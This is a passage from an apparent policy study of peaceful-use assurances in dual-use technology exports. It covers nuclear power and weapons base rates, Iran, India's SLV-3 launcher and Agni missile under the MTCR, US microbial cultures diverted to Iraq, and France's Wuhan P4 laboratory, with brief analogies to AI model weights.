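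The other obstacle is dependence on imported fuel. Most power reactors use ordinary water and enriched uranium. Miller counts 31 countries with nuclear power programmes in operation, but only 12 that make fuel rods for this type of reactor. A country caught working on a bomb could lose its fuel and with it part of its electricity. Taiwan fits this account well, with its six power reactors running on imported enriched uranium. The account does not cover CIRUS, Dimona or the reactor at Taiwan's nuclear research institute, because Miller deliberately excludes research reactors. Research reactors can make plutonium without supplying electricity, so a government loses less if suppliers cut them off.

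Miller analysed each country in each year from 1954 to 2000. After adjusting for wealth and industry, he found that having a power reactor running or under construction raised the odds of starting a weapons programme by about 40 per cent, but this estimate was not distinguishable from no effect. Industrial capacity raised the odds about sevenfold. The estimated effect of nuclear energy was negative in seven of nine models, though never clearly so. Argentina was the only country with a power reactor running before its weapons programme began, and scholars dispute whether it ever intended to build a bomb.

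Miller acknowledges that rare events make a real effect hard to detect. His results are good evidence against the idea that power stations commonly lead to bombs, but they cannot rule out a modest effect. They are also consistent with Fuhrmann's claim about research reactors and training, which Miller did not test.

### A rough base rate

The estimate below of how often a country with nuclear power ends up with a bomb uses Miller's unadjusted figures. It assumes that the yearly chance of starting a weapons programme stays the same for thirty years, and multiplies the chance of starting one in that time by the share of weapons programmes since 1954 that succeeded.

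| | Power reactor running or under construction | No such reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Country-years observed, 1954–2000 | 780 | 5,418 |
| Chance per year of starting a weapons programme | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Chance over thirty years | about 14% | about 6% |
| Weapons programmes that produced a bomb | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| Chance of a bomb from a programme begun in those thirty years | about 6% | about 2% |

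On these figures, about 94 of every 100 countries that kept up a nuclear energy programme for thirty years would not get a bomb. The risk is still nearly three times as high as in countries without an energy programme, though most of the difference probably reflects wealth and industry. With the lower yearly rate of starting a weapons programme and Miller's adjusted success rate of 40 per cent, about 8 in 100 would start one and between 3 and 4 would succeed.

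The yearly figure of 0.51 per cent comes from about four starts. One more start would raise the thirty-year chance from 14 per cent to about 18 per cent, and one fewer would lower it to about 11 per cent.

Kroenig's figures give a very different rate for sensitive help. Three of the 12 recipients (25 per cent) had a bomb by 2000, compared with six of the other 144 countries (about 4 per cent). North Korea, also a recipient, tested a weapon in 2006, which raises the count to four of 12. An average across all nuclear trade is therefore a poor guide to any particular sale. A supplier would do better to consider what it is selling and how threatened the customer feels.

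None of these percentages measures how often recipients broke their promises. Since 1954, 17 weapons programmes have come to light, in a world of roughly 156 countries by Kroenig's count. Some of the 17 governments had made no relevant promise, while Romania broke one and is not among the 17. Dividing by the number of agreements would be worse, because India's test could call its promises to several suppliers into question at once. Most recipients probably kept their word, but many of them gave up nothing by doing so.

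### Scientists who could leave

Jacques Hymans questions Fuhrmann and Kroenig's shared assumption that the recipient gains whatever the supplier gives. Studies of technology transfer in other fields have found that recipients often don't, partly because much skill comes only from hands-on experience. Hymans adds that civilian cooperation can weaken a weapons effort by changing what its scientists can do.

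A bomb programme needs top scientists to spend years on secret work that other countries disapprove of. Hymans uses the economist Albert Hirschman's idea that unhappy members of an organisation can leave, complain or stay loyal. Foreign training gives scientists contacts and job prospects abroad, which makes it easier for them to leave. It also makes complaining safer, because the government needs to keep its staff.

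Hymans's test case is Yugoslavia under Josip Broz Tito, which received generous help from the United States, the Soviet Union and European states when controls were minimal. Its scientists protested or left, and the programme collapsed sooner than it otherwise would have, although on the usual view the help should have moved the country quickly towards a weapon. Miller's data record Yugoslavia as a country that considered the bomb without pursuing it, but they do not show that foreign help may have been part of the reason.

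One country's experience can't show how common this is, and Hymans claims only that it applies to many developing countries, not all. In India, engineers whom Canada had trained at Chalk River helped to run CIRUS for decades after Canada withdrew. Taiwan's experience supports Hymans, though. Its military sent Chang Hsien-yi to Oak Ridge, and he worked on the weapons programme for years before exposing it. The scientists' choices in Yugoslavia and Taiwan didn't depend on anything in a supply contract. A supplier might make such choices more likely by training people in its own laboratories, but it can't make them a term of the agreement.

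### Iran under two governments

The United States gave Iran civilian nuclear help from 1957 to 1979, when the Shah was an American ally. It supplied the Tehran Research Reactor, enriched uranium to run it, and hot cells. According to Fuhrmann, Washington wanted to strengthen the alliance and influence Iran's oil prices. It was more careful about larger plants, and in the 1970s it resisted imports of reprocessing or enrichment technology by five countries, including Iran.

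The 1979 revolution replaced the Shah with an Islamic government hostile to the United States. Iran was still bound by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the American officials who approved the exports had relied on the alliance as well as the legal promise. The revolution ended the alliance and most of their leverage, while the American-supplied reactor remained in Tehran. From 1988 to 1992 Iran secretly experimented with separating plutonium, using fuel pellets it had irradiated in that reactor.

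In 1988 the United States also made Taiwan dismantle a hot cell. Taiwan needed American protection, unlike Iran, whose treaty obligations were, if anything, clearer. A supplier that relies on a friendly government risks the equipment outlasting that government, since a research reactor can run for half a century.

American help was probably not the most important foreign contribution to Iran's programme. Kroenig records sensitive help from China and Pakistan between 1984 and 1995, including help with enrichment, which provides a route to a bomb without a reactor. Fuhrmann writes that American aid "indirectly" strengthened the weapons effort, and the plutonium experiments support that limited claim.

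Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025. That September, the Belfer Center (2025) at Harvard wrote that policymakers were still unsure whether Iran could or would rebuild it. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), Iran's nuclear potential still concerned its neighbours in September 2026, and Saudi officials had threatened to seek nuclear weapons to match any Iranian capability.

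The United States has proposed a nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia that includes a path to enriching uranium up to 20 per cent, possibly with American technology. Saudi Arabia says it wants only reactor fuel, but it has refused the Additional Protocol, the IAEA's stricter inspection rules, which 140 states had accepted by Robichaud's count. The low average risk for countries with power reactors would be a misleading guide to Saudi Arabia, because it fears a rival, as countries did in Fuhrmann's riskiest cases, and because enrichment technology is on Kroenig's list of sensitive help.

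Enrichment at home would also weaken the restraint that Miller describes, because a country that makes its own fuel has less to fear from a cut-off. Fuhrmann recommends that suppliers require customers to give up enrichment and reprocessing altogether. The United States may find that harder to insist on than it once did. Miller (2024) notes that its share of the civilian nuclear market has shrunk over recent decades, and so has its leverage as a supplier.

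## India's space launcher and the Agni missile

On 22 May 1989 India tested Agni, a missile designed to carry one tonne about 2,400 kilometres. Its first stage came from the SLV-3, a rocket that India's civilian space programme had built to put small satellites into orbit. The United States, France and West Germany had helped that programme with some hardware but mostly with knowledge, which Indian engineers gained from training courses, design reports, joint experiments and visits to foreign laboratories. Little of this help seems to have come with a promise about how India would use it.

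A satellite launcher and a long-range missile are nearly the same machine. Both have rocket stages that fire in turn and drop away, and both need light casings and a guidance system. A missile also needs a heat shield to protect its warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere. Speier writes in *U.S. Space Aid to India* that someone once asked President Kennedy how the rocket that put John Glenn into orbit differed from the same rocket aimed at the Soviet Union. Kennedy answered "Attitude", which is also the engineering term for the direction a rocket points. Speier adds that the five older nuclear powers turned missiles into launchers, while India turned a launcher into a missile.

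### Lessons at Thumba

In October 1962 NASA and India's Department of Atomic Energy agreed to study the upper atmosphere near the magnetic equator with sounding rockets, which carry instruments up for a few minutes and fall back. NASA lent India nine rockets, a launcher, radar and tracking equipment for a new range at Thumba, in Kerala. It also trained eight Indians for about six months. According to *Space for Development* (Maharaj, 2011), a history based on American and Indian records, they learned to assemble imported rockets, launch them safely, track them and collect the data. The training did not cover designing or building a rocket. The first launch, on 21 November 1963, carried a French experiment.

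The State Department thought the project would draw Indian scientists towards the United States and away from the Soviet Union. It required that no classified information be shared. Maharaj summarizes the agreement's terms on equipment, training and costs, but mentions no limit on what the trainees might do later. India opened the range to other countries under United Nations sponsorship, which designated the site for peaceful research but did not bind the people who worked there.

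One of those trained was A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, who later became Agni's chief designer and, in 2002, India's president. Gary Milhollin, who also pursued the heavy-water cases, stresses this training in *India's Missiles* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1989). Kalam spent four months in the United States in 1963–64. He visited NASA's Langley centre, where engineers had conceived the Scout, a small satellite launcher, and Wallops Island, where NASA flew it.

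### India asks for the Scout

After China's nuclear test of October 1964, India's scientific leaders wanted to restore the country's prestige with a technical success. In February 1965 Homi Bhabha, who had also negotiated the CIRUS deal, asked NASA what a launcher like the Scout would cost and how long it would take to develop. The Scout had four solid-fuel stages, and its designers had drawn on motors from American missiles, including the Navy's Polaris.

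Arnold Frutkin, who ran NASA's international programmes, replied on 10 March that India could in principle buy Scouts for scientific research, but that the State Department would have to decide on any transfer of the technology under the rules for munitions. Milhollin writes that NASA nevertheless sent India technical reports on the Scout's unclassified design. He gives no source, though Maharaj agrees that such reports were readily available to Indian engineers.

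Frutkin did not think an American refusal would stop India. He had told the State Department that India could probably build a launcher in eight to ten years with French and Japanese help, or in seven to eight with American help. He was also wary of sending experts to teach rocketry in India. In 1964 G. B. Pant, a professor at India's Birla Institute of Technology, had asked NASA for an expert in solid-fuel rockets. The State Department approved, and NASA arranged for a Princeton specialist to work there on the theory of rocket propulsion. When Pant asked for two more experts, Frutkin warned that the institute had closer ties to India's rocket builders than Pant had admitted, and that American help might contribute to a regional arms race.

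India asked again after China launched a satellite in April 1970. Some American officials now favoured sharing unclassified technology up to the level of the Scout, in return for an assurance of peaceful use. Japan had set a precedent by promising to use launchers developed with American help only for peaceful purposes and not to pass on the technology without consent. Robert Clark, of the State Department's munitions office, wanted Washington to define "Scout technology" beforehand, because it had left the equivalent term vague with Japan. The American embassy in New Delhi thought a refusal would make it harder to monitor India's programme or steer it towards peaceful uses.

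No agreement followed. In June 1973, after India had announced that it was developing missiles for its armed forces, another munitions official advised against releasing even the gyroscopes that a guidance system needs. The United States had therefore refused the one transfer on which it planned to seek a peaceful-use assurance. India's engineers kept the knowledge they already had, which no such assurance covered.

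### Who designed the SLV-3?

Vikram Sarabhai, the founder of India's space programme, said openly in 1970 that its first goal was "a satellite launcher of the Scout type" (quoted in Mistry, 2001, *The Geostrategic Implications of India's Space Program*). So writers agree that the Scout was the model for the SLV-3, but they disagree about how much of it India copied.

Milhollin calls the two designs virtually identical. Both rockets were 23 metres long, had four similar solid-fuel stages and could put 40 kilograms into a low orbit. Both used open-loop guidance, which keeps a rocket pointed correctly along a preset path but cannot bring it back if it drifts off. *Indian Missiles*, from Milhollin's own organisation, the Wisconsin Project, calls the SLV-3 a "carbon copy". Kalam, who directed the SLV-3 project, told Maharaj that the rocket was "100 percent indigenous".

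Maharaj sides mostly with the Indian engineers. He found no evidence in the American archives that NASA had handed over blueprints. He follows the Indian writer Gopal Raj, who concluded that India built the rocket from freely available reports and fifteen years of work on progressively larger sounding rockets. The SLV-3's engineers built its first stage in segments, for instance, while the Scout's was a single motor. They used a French type of steel they knew from making French sounding rockets under licence. When American suppliers or officials refused them a propellant ingredient, gyroscope details and a vibration-test table, they made the ingredient in India, bought a guidance unit from France and got the table from Britain.

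That history also undercuts the claim of complete independence. In 1971 the engineer C. R. Sathya went to Wallops Island to look at the Scout's upper stages, whose casings, like those planned for the SLV-3, were made of glass fibre. "The visit opened my eyes," Sathya said later. Sathya also obtained a cut piece of an American casing, which suggested how to design the joints. India seems to have taken the Scout's general layout and some of its solutions, and then had to work out for itself how to make the parts, which was probably harder than the layout.

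Milhollin's emphasis on Kalam's NASA course also looks misplaced. Y. J. Rao managed the design work, which the team finished in October 1971, before Kalam took over the project. Rao had a doctorate from the University of Minnesota and had worked on missile control systems at Honeywell and on re-entry aerodynamics at a NASA centre in California. S. C. Gupta, who led the guidance work, had a doctorate from the University of Pennsylvania. Ordinary graduate study and early jobs abroad probably taught India's engineers more about rocket design than the NASA course did. It would have been unusual to ask a doctoral student for a peaceful-use assurance.

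The SLV-3 failed on its first flight in August 1979. On 18 July 1980 it put a 35-kilogram satellite into orbit, making India the sixth country to launch one.

### French and West German teaching

France's main contribution was in liquid-fuel engines, which are more complex than solid-fuel motors. In the mid-1970s Indian engineers helped the French company Société Européenne de Propulsion develop the Viking engine for Europe's Ariane launcher. India then built its own version, the Vikas, under licence and used it in a much larger launcher in the 1990s.

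Milhollin considers West German help more important. It came through the government's aerospace agency, now called DLR, and covered three subjects:

- **Testing.** In 1974–75 DLR tested a model of the SLV-3's first stage in its wind tunnel near Cologne. It also designed a facility for testing rockets under high-altitude conditions and trained Indians to use it.
- **Composites.** These are light, heat-resistant materials made of fibres set in resin, suitable for nozzles and nose cones. From the mid-1970s Indian scientists learned at Stuttgart and Braunschweig how to make them and check their quality. DLR later supplied the documents for a precision machine that winds the fibres, and India built one in 1985–86.
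- **Guidance.** In 1978 an Indian rocket carried a German instrument that used radio signals from the ground to work out which way the rocket was pointing. India tested its own version in 1982. The two countries then developed a computer that could calculate a spacecraft's position and speed without help from the ground, in a project called APC-Rex that ran until 1989.

India paired this last project with one of its own. In 1982 it announced that its next launchers would have closed-loop guidance, which can correct a rocket's course if it drifts. Both projects used a 16-bit Motorola microprocessor.

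### What reached Agni

In February 1982 Kalam left the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) for the defence ministry's research organisation, and the following year India began a programme to build five missiles. Mistry reports that only about a dozen scientists went with him and that ISRO's early leaders had opposed military uses of their rockets.

Maharaj found evidence that the space programme had nonetheless considered a missile much earlier. In July 1972, eight years before the SLV-3 reached orbit, Rao wrote a feasibility study of ballistic missiles based on its booster. In 1974 ISRO's chairman, Satish Dhawan, told a member of parliament that the agency could build an intermediate-range missile if the government wanted one. Engineers who knew that a missile was possible could still have opposed building it.

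Milhollin argued that Agni's main parts came from civilian cooperation. The evidence is much better for some of them than for others.

| Part of Agni | Suggested civilian or foreign origin | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | SLV-3 first stage, which DLR had tested as a model | Documented. It was India's only solid-fuel motor of that size, and Mistry and Speier also identify it |
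| Second stage | French training in liquid fuel, by way of India's short-range Prithvi missile | Inferred and doubtful. Mistry traces Prithvi's engine to the SA-2, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile |
| Heat shield | German training in composites | The training is documented, its use in Agni inferred. Indian officials called the shield domestically developed |
| Guidance | The German-Indian navigation work | Inferred from timing and a shared microprocessor |

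Guidance is the most important of the inferred links. Milhollin compared the yearly reports on APC-Rex with those on India's own rockets and showed that the two computers reached similar stages at about the same time. India had not described Agni's guidance system, but the space programme's reports mentioned only one guidance computer. He reasoned that Agni must have used it, unless India had secretly invented another.

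Milhollin understates the chance that India developed its own guidance system for Agni in secret. A defence laboratory built the missile, and it had no reason to describe its work in a space agency's reports. The laboratory had worked on missiles since before 1975, and the microprocessor was a commercial product. But India had few rocket engineers, and ISRO and the defence laboratories often shared problems and people. German teaching probably influenced Agni's guidance, but Milhollin did not show that the missile used the German system itself.

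Indian leaders presented the missile as peaceful and home-made. Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi called it "an R&D vehicle, not a weapons system". In the memoir *Wings of Fire*, Kalam called Agni part of an effort to end India's "subordination to industrialized nations". He also called the Prithvi missile "hundred per cent indigenous in all respects", although it drew on Soviet technology. Sarabhai wanted launchers for communications satellites, and India's later rockets did launch civilian ones, so Milhollin went too far in thinking the space programme had been a cover from the start. He reasoned that no country had ever built long-range rockets simply to explore space.

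### The Missile Technology Control Regime

In April 1987, the United States and its six partners in the annual economic summits, including France and West Germany, announced the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a set of common rules for missile exports that they had secretly negotiated. The strictest rules cover rockets that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, along with their stages, large engines, guidance sets and heat shields. Members should nearly always refuse to export these, whatever the stated purpose. They have more discretion over items such as propellants, motor casings and fibre-winding machines.

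Speier, who helped negotiate the regime for the United States, recalls that it took a year and a half of difficult talks for all seven governments to agree to treat space launchers as strictly as missiles. The guidelines still protect national space programmes, but only if nothing in them could help to deliver weapons of mass destruction. Any sizeable launcher could help, so this condition removes most of the protection. SIPRI's *NewSpace and the Commercialization of the Space Industry* (2022) confirms that space programmes have no general exemption.

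If a listed item could help a missile programme, the exporting government needed assurances from the recipient's government. The 1993 rules, in the U.S. Government's *Missile Technology Control Regime*, required the recipient to promise to use the item only for the stated purpose and not to modify or copy it without consent. The recipient also had to promise not to pass on the item, copies of it or anything derived from it. This resembles the nuclear suppliers' replica clause. The regime is an understanding among governments, not a treaty. Each member decides on its own exports, and there are no inspectors or agreed penalties.

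The 1993 rules also covered teaching, because they defined technology to include training, skills and consulting. The lessons at Stuttgart would have counted if they concerned a listed item. But the rules excluded basic research and anything in the public domain, meaning available without limits on passing it on. NASA's unclassified Scout reports would probably have fallen outside them. A rule worded the same way would probably also exclude an AI model whose weights anyone may download and redistribute.

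West Germany's work with India was an early test of the 1987 export rules. According to Milhollin, the rules barred exports of technology for processing navigation data in real time unless the exporter had specific assurances that it would not be used for missiles. APC-Rex continued for two more years. Milhollin concluded that West Germany may have broken the rules if the technology reached India's missiles, but he did not establish whether West Germany had asked India for such an assurance. If it had, West Germany would also have been the one to judge whether India kept its word.

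### The Russian engines

India's deal for cryogenic engines was a clearer test. These engines burn gases kept liquid at very low temperatures and can lift heavy satellites to high orbits, and India wanted them for a new launcher. In 1990 Congress passed a law imposing sanctions for missile proliferation, and two weeks later, Speier writes, the Soviet Union agreed to supply India with the engines and the technology to make them. The Soviet Union was not one of the regime's seven founders. From 1992 the United States sanctioned ISRO and Glavkosmos, the Russian seller.

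India argued that the engines were suitable only for space launchers. An American official told the Wisconsin Project, "If you can do space launches, you can do ballistic missiles." India had the better technical argument about this engine, because a missile with a cryogenic stage takes a long time to prepare for launch, which leaves it exposed to attack. Speier himself makes this point about a possible Indian intercontinental missile. But Washington also considered India's record, and Agni had flown only a year before the deal.

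In 1993 Russia agreed to sell India a small number of engines without the production technology, and the United States lifted its sanctions on Russia. India could use the engines it bought but could not make more. The pressure came from an American law and from Russia's wish for better relations with Washington, because the regime itself could not punish anyone.

The restrictions slowed India but did not stop it. ISRO's first ground test of its own cryogenic engine failed in 2000. Mistry found that no project had ended because of the controls, but that when suppliers refused an item, Indian industry typically took five years to produce it and spending rose by about 10 per cent. India suspended Agni in 1996 for its own reasons and revived it after its 1998 nuclear tests.

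In 1999 Kalam said that he wanted to "devalue missiles by selling the technology to many nations". In 2005 India promised the United States that it would follow the MTCR's guidelines, and it joined in June 2016. As a supplier, it now decides whether to trust other countries' assurances. Supporters could say that these commitments made a potential exporter more careful. Speier had warned in 2006 that adherence might instead shield Indian exporters from American sanctions, and that the deal did nothing about India's own long-range missiles. NASA and ISRO have since jointly built a radar for an Earth-observation satellite, according to The Diplomat's *The Long Evolution of India-US Space Relations*.

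### Did India break a promise?

For most of the foreign help to India's space programme, nobody has shown that India broke a peaceful-use promise by building Agni. Even the Wisconsin Project, a severe critic, writes that India "has never promised not to make nuclear-capable missiles". With CIRUS, India had signed a promise, and the dispute was about what it meant. The space programme's suppliers relied instead on its civilian character and on India's repeated statements that its space work served development. Those statements described a policy, which India could change. The possible exception is the German guidance work, where it is uncertain both whether India gave an assurance and whether Agni used the technology.

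It would have been difficult to cover knowledge with a peaceful-use promise. Norway could at least argue over how much of Dimona's plutonium its heavy water had produced, but nobody can calculate how much of Agni came from Minnesota, Wallops Island, Stuttgart or India's own test stands. A supplier can't ask for knowledge back or see what an engineer does with it after changing employers, as Kalam did in 1982. Published reports don't even have a particular recipient who could make the promise.

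A promise about the rocket itself would have been more practical. Japan's assurance covered launchers developed with American help, regardless of what its engineers had learned along the way. If India had given the same assurance for the SLV-3, using the rocket's first stage in a missile would have been a breach. Outsiders could have detected it, since Milhollin recognised the stage partly by the size of its motor. In exchange, the United States would have had to give India a launcher sooner. Frutkin said in 2007 that it should have done so, because India would get its rocket either with American goodwill or "over our dead bodies".

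India might still have broken such a promise. It had lost a border war to China in 1962 and had no protection comparable to Japan's alliance with the United States. An assurance on the SLV-3 would have given Washington grounds to object when Kalam moved to the missile programme, seven years before Agni flew. Washington might not have acted on those grounds, though, given how it treated the heavy water in CIRUS.

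## Microbial cultures sold to Iraq and the French-built laboratory in Wuhan

A supplier cannot take back what an engineer has learned, or really take back a living sample. Between 1985 and 1989 an American culture collection sent disease-causing microbes to Iraqi ministries and a university, which had said they were for medical research. Some of the samples ended up in Iraq's biological weapons programme. In 2004 France agreed to help China build a laboratory in Wuhan for the most dangerous viruses, but soon after it opened, French officials could no longer say what was happening inside.

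### American samples for Iraq

Medical laboratories use known strains of microbes to check diagnoses, test drugs and develop vaccines. They buy these strains from culture collections, which keep identified living samples. One of the largest is the American Type Culture Collection, a non-profit that sells to laboratories around the world.

After many American veterans of the 1991 Gulf War fell ill, Senator Donald Riegle, who chaired the committee that oversaw export licensing, asked the Commerce Department what biological material the United States had sent to Iraq. His report to the Senate, *Arming Iraq* (Riegle, 1994), lists shipments in February 1985, May 1986 and September 1988, all approved by the Commerce Department. The recipients included the ministries of higher education and trade, a state drug company and the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission. The supplier had not weakened the microbes,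 so Iraq could grow more of them. According to the Defense Department's 1992 report on the war, Iraq's weapons programme had concentrated on two of the bacteria sent.

Riegle's staff could not get any records from before 1985, so the list may be incomplete.

### Who checked the stated use

Iraq's assurance was a statement of purpose on a licence application, and the Commerce Department, whose main job is to promote trade, decided whether to believe it. The Wisconsin Project's *Licensing Mass Destruction* covers 771 licences for dual-use goods that the department approved for Iraq between 1985 and August 1990. Most were for goods such as computers and machine tools, not cultures, but the report shows how the department handled such statements from Iraq.

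The Commerce Department's own rules required it to ask whether the stated use was acceptable and whether the goods could help a nuclear or missile programme. In about 97 per cent of the cases it answered those questions alone, or with only the Energy or State Department agreeing. The Pentagon, the arms control agency and the intelligence agencies had no say on proliferation risk in those cases. When the CIA called a special meeting on Iraq in early 1989, Commerce stayed away because its "judgment might be contaminated". It also approved a sale of machine tools to a buyer that had written that it wanted them for work on "rocketcases".

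The Wisconsin Project wanted Congress to take dual-use licensing away from Commerce, so it had reason to choose the worst examples, but its figures come from the department's own list. They suggest that the government's main weakness was its choice of whom to consult. Riegle said that the United States had long suspected Iraq of researching biological weapons. An official who knew this might have questioned an order for cultures. Without that knowledge, the order would have looked like a ministry buying ordinary medical supplies, since a hospital laboratory and a weapons laboratory can order the same sample.

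Iraq's record should also have raised doubts about its assurances. In the mid-1980s, UN investigators confirmed that it was using chemical weapons against Iran in violation of the 1925 Geneva Protocol. The US Commerce Department was approving shipments of cultures to Iraq during the same years.

### Why a living sample cannot be accounted for

Inspectors can account for heavy water or plutonium by comparing quantities, but this doesn't work for a microbial culture. A laboratory can grow more from one vial, freeze it in portions and pass samples to other laboratories for decades. It can then show an inspector the original vial, or destroy it in front of witnesses, and still have the culture.

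A supplier of microbial cultures lacks some of the powers it would have over other goods. A right to demand the cultures back is worthless, because the recipient keeps whatever it has grown. Cutting off deliveries doesn't work either, since a laboratory that maintains its stock never needs another one. Nearly all the control therefore has to come before shipment, when a licensing officer reads the application. The same is true of model weights, because the recipient can keep copies.

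Genetics makes up for some of this. Unlike heavy water, a microbe often carries genetic evidence of its strain, and this can link a weapon to a particular collection. The evidence doesn't show how much of the microbe the recipient has grown, and it may not identify the customer either, since collections sell the same strain to many customers.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans biological weapons. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire microbes or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. The ban depends on purpose and amount, so no microbe is illegal in itself. Members also promise not to help anyone else make such weapons.

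Under Article X of the Convention, members have a right to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful uses of biology, and are supposed to avoid hampering one another's development. Like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Convention offers access to technology in return for giving up a weapon. A supplier that fills a suspicious order may be helping to make a weapon, but if it refuses a legitimate one, the customer can complain that the supplier is ignoring Article X. Several developing countries have long made that complaint about Western export controls.

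Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Convention has no inspectors. France at first stayed out for this reason, according to a French government answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. France banned biological weapons by its own law in June 1972 but did not join the Convention until September 1984. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action. In 1986 the Convention's members agreed to exchange information about certain laboratories. Later talks on inspections collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose companies' secrets.

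Iraq had signed the Convention in 1972 but had not ratified it when the samples arrived. A government that has only signed a treaty should not defeat its purpose, but the detailed terms do not yet bind it. Iraq therefore had a weaker duty than a full member and could not claim a member's rights under Article X. The United States was free to refuse the orders. Iraq ratified the Convention only in 1991, after the Security Council called on it to do so in the ceasefire terms.

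### Counting what the microbes eat

The ceasefire required Iraq to give up its biological weapons and admit inspectors from a new body, the UN Special Commission, which gave outsiders a view of Iraq's laboratories that no supplier had ever had. Riegle told the Senate that Iraq had kept the inspectors out of four suspect plants for a year and a half. His claim is hard to reconcile with the commission's own timeline, since its first biological team went to Iraq's main research site in August 1991.

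Iraq admitted to a small research programme but denied having made any weapons. It described a large plant at Al Hakam as an animal feed factory. Much of the equipment would have looked the same whether the plant made feed or weapons, and even with access, the inspectors could not disprove Iraq's story for almost four years.

The commission made progress by tracking growth medium, the nutrient mixture on which laboratories raise microbes. Unlike the microbes, the medium does not reproduce, and it gets used up. Hospitals need small amounts of it to diagnose infections, so the commission collected sales records from foreign suppliers and compared Iraq's purchases with what its hospitals could plausibly use. It found that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes, mostly in 1988, while its hospitals needed less than 200 kilograms a year.

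About 17 tonnes of the growth medium had disappeared. Iraq said that its health ministry had ordered too much by mistake, and that rioters had destroyed the missing part in provincial stores after the war. The inspectors did not believe this. They linked the weapons programme to the office that had imported the medium, and concluded that the University of Baghdad had served as a front for obtaining cultures. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents. In August Hussein Kamil, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run Iraq's weapons industries, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had also filled bombs and missile warheads with them.

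The import figures disproved the cover story, and a defection revealed much of the rest, much as Chang Hsien-yi's evidence did in Taiwan. Checking import figures worked in Iraq because the programme was large and the suppliers kept records. It would work less well on a programme small enough to hide within normal medical demand.

Inspectors could estimate from the missing medium how much biological agent Iraq might have produced, but they could not determine whether any of it still existed. In January 2003, as part of the case against Iraq, President George W. Bush cited an estimate of the anthrax that Iraq had not accounted for, which was based largely on the missing medium. The United States invaded two months later. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, found no stocks and concluded that Iraq had probably destroyed them in the early 1990s. Inspectors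 had been right about the diversion, but some governments then treated the missing medium as stronger evidence of surviving stocks than it was.

### What the American samples contributed

There is good evidence that Iraq diverted some of the cultures to weapons. The US Commerce Department approved the shipments, the buyers said the cultures were for medical use, and UN inspectors linked one buyer to the weapons programme. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group reported that the programme had chosen a strain from the American collection for one of its main agents, so the stated use was false for at least that strain.

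An American refusal to supply the cultures would probably have delayed Iraq's biological weapons programme and removed a convenient source, but not stopped the programme. The Defense Department thought that it had probably begun in the late 1970s, years before the earliest shipment on Riegle's list. Large-scale production started in 1989 and needed plants, equipment, trained staff and tonnes of growth medium, much of which came from European companies. Iraq also bought cultures from a French collection. The American shipments therefore don't show that the United States gave Iraq its biological weapons, as people sometimes claim.

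Riegle also suggested that the exports might explain the veterans' illnesses, though he stressed the word "may". Nobody has found good evidence that Iraq used biological weapons in the Gulf War, and a presidential committee concluded in 1996 that the science did not support a link between such weapons and the illnesses. Riegle also wondered whether officials had allowed the exports because they expected Iraq to use the samples on Iran. The United States did favour Iraq in its war with Iran, but the licensing record fits the simpler explanation that Commerce wanted the trade and seldom consulted anyone who might have objected.

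The Australia Group, an informal association of governments that had coordinated export controls on chemical-weapon ingredients since 1985, added microbes and related equipment to its lists in the early 1990s. Each member decides on its own export licences, as in the missile exporters' regime.

### France's agreement with China

The SARS epidemic of 2003 led China to seek the laboratory that was later built in Wuhan. It is a level 4 laboratory, or P4, the strictest level of containment, and can handle viruses such as Ebola that kill many of the people they infect and have few or no treatments. France had a well-regarded P4 laboratory in Lyon that could serve as a model.

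France's motives were partly diplomatic. According to Le Monde (2020), it feared isolation after opposing the American-led war in Iraq, and its foreign minister wanted closer ties with Moscow and Beijing. The businessman Alain Mérieux, whose family foundation had built the Lyon laboratory, had campaigned for the project since the 1990s. The fullest account is Laske and Massey's article on the French news site Mediapart, *The strange saga of how France helped build Wuhan's top-security virus lab*, which quotes both the agreement and officials who worked on it.

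On 9 October 2004, Presidents Jacques Chirac and Hu Jintao oversaw the signing of the agreement authorising France to transfer the parts and know-how for a level 4 laboratory at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The Biological Weapons Convention, which China had joined in 1984, already barred it from using any laboratory for weapons. The 2004 agreement and its 2006 amendment were meant to let France see how the laboratory was run.

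| What the two sides agreed or announced | What came of it |
|---|---|
| China would strengthen its rules on holding and moving dangerous microbes, drawing on French law, with an inventory and inspection of strains (2004) | French officials worked on the rules for years, but said that they had no answer if China did not comply |
| Chinese biosafety standards would come into line with international ones (2006) | One French expert has advised the institute since 2017 |
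| A joint committee would help to set the research programmes, monitor them and report every year (2004) | It last met in June 2016, before the laboratory opened |
| About fifty French scientists would take part (2017) | By 2020 no French researcher was working there |

The joint committee was the part of the arrangement that could have kept France informed. It was weaker than Norway's right to inspect Israel's heavy water, because it would stop working as soon as either side stopped attending.

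### The warnings in Paris

French officials had concerns about the laboratory from the start. Gérard Araud, director of strategic affairs at the foreign ministry until 2003, told Le Monde that the ministry was convinced China wanted a biological weapons research programme, as other countries did. He said it was very hard to be sure that the laboratory would not contribute to one in some way. The defence ministry and the foreign intelligence service also opposed the laboratory. Some officials feared that China would copy it and put the copy under the army's control.

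One senior official told Laske and Massey that before 2002 the government had asked for guarantees that were meant to be hard to meet, as a way to stop the project. Many of these guarantees were dropped when political leaders decided to go ahead. The same official said that most experts had rightly judged that France "couldn't monitor anything at all". Another civil servant recalled asking what France would do if China did not comply, and hearing from managers that they had nothing to propose.

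Hervé Raoul, who directed the Lyon laboratory, took the other side. He told Le Monde that research on viruses always attracts fears of germ warfare, and that scientific cooperation is a good way to keep a laboratory from being used for other purposes. This is plausible where foreign scientists work in the building every day, but the cooperation his argument depended on failed to materialise in Wuhan.

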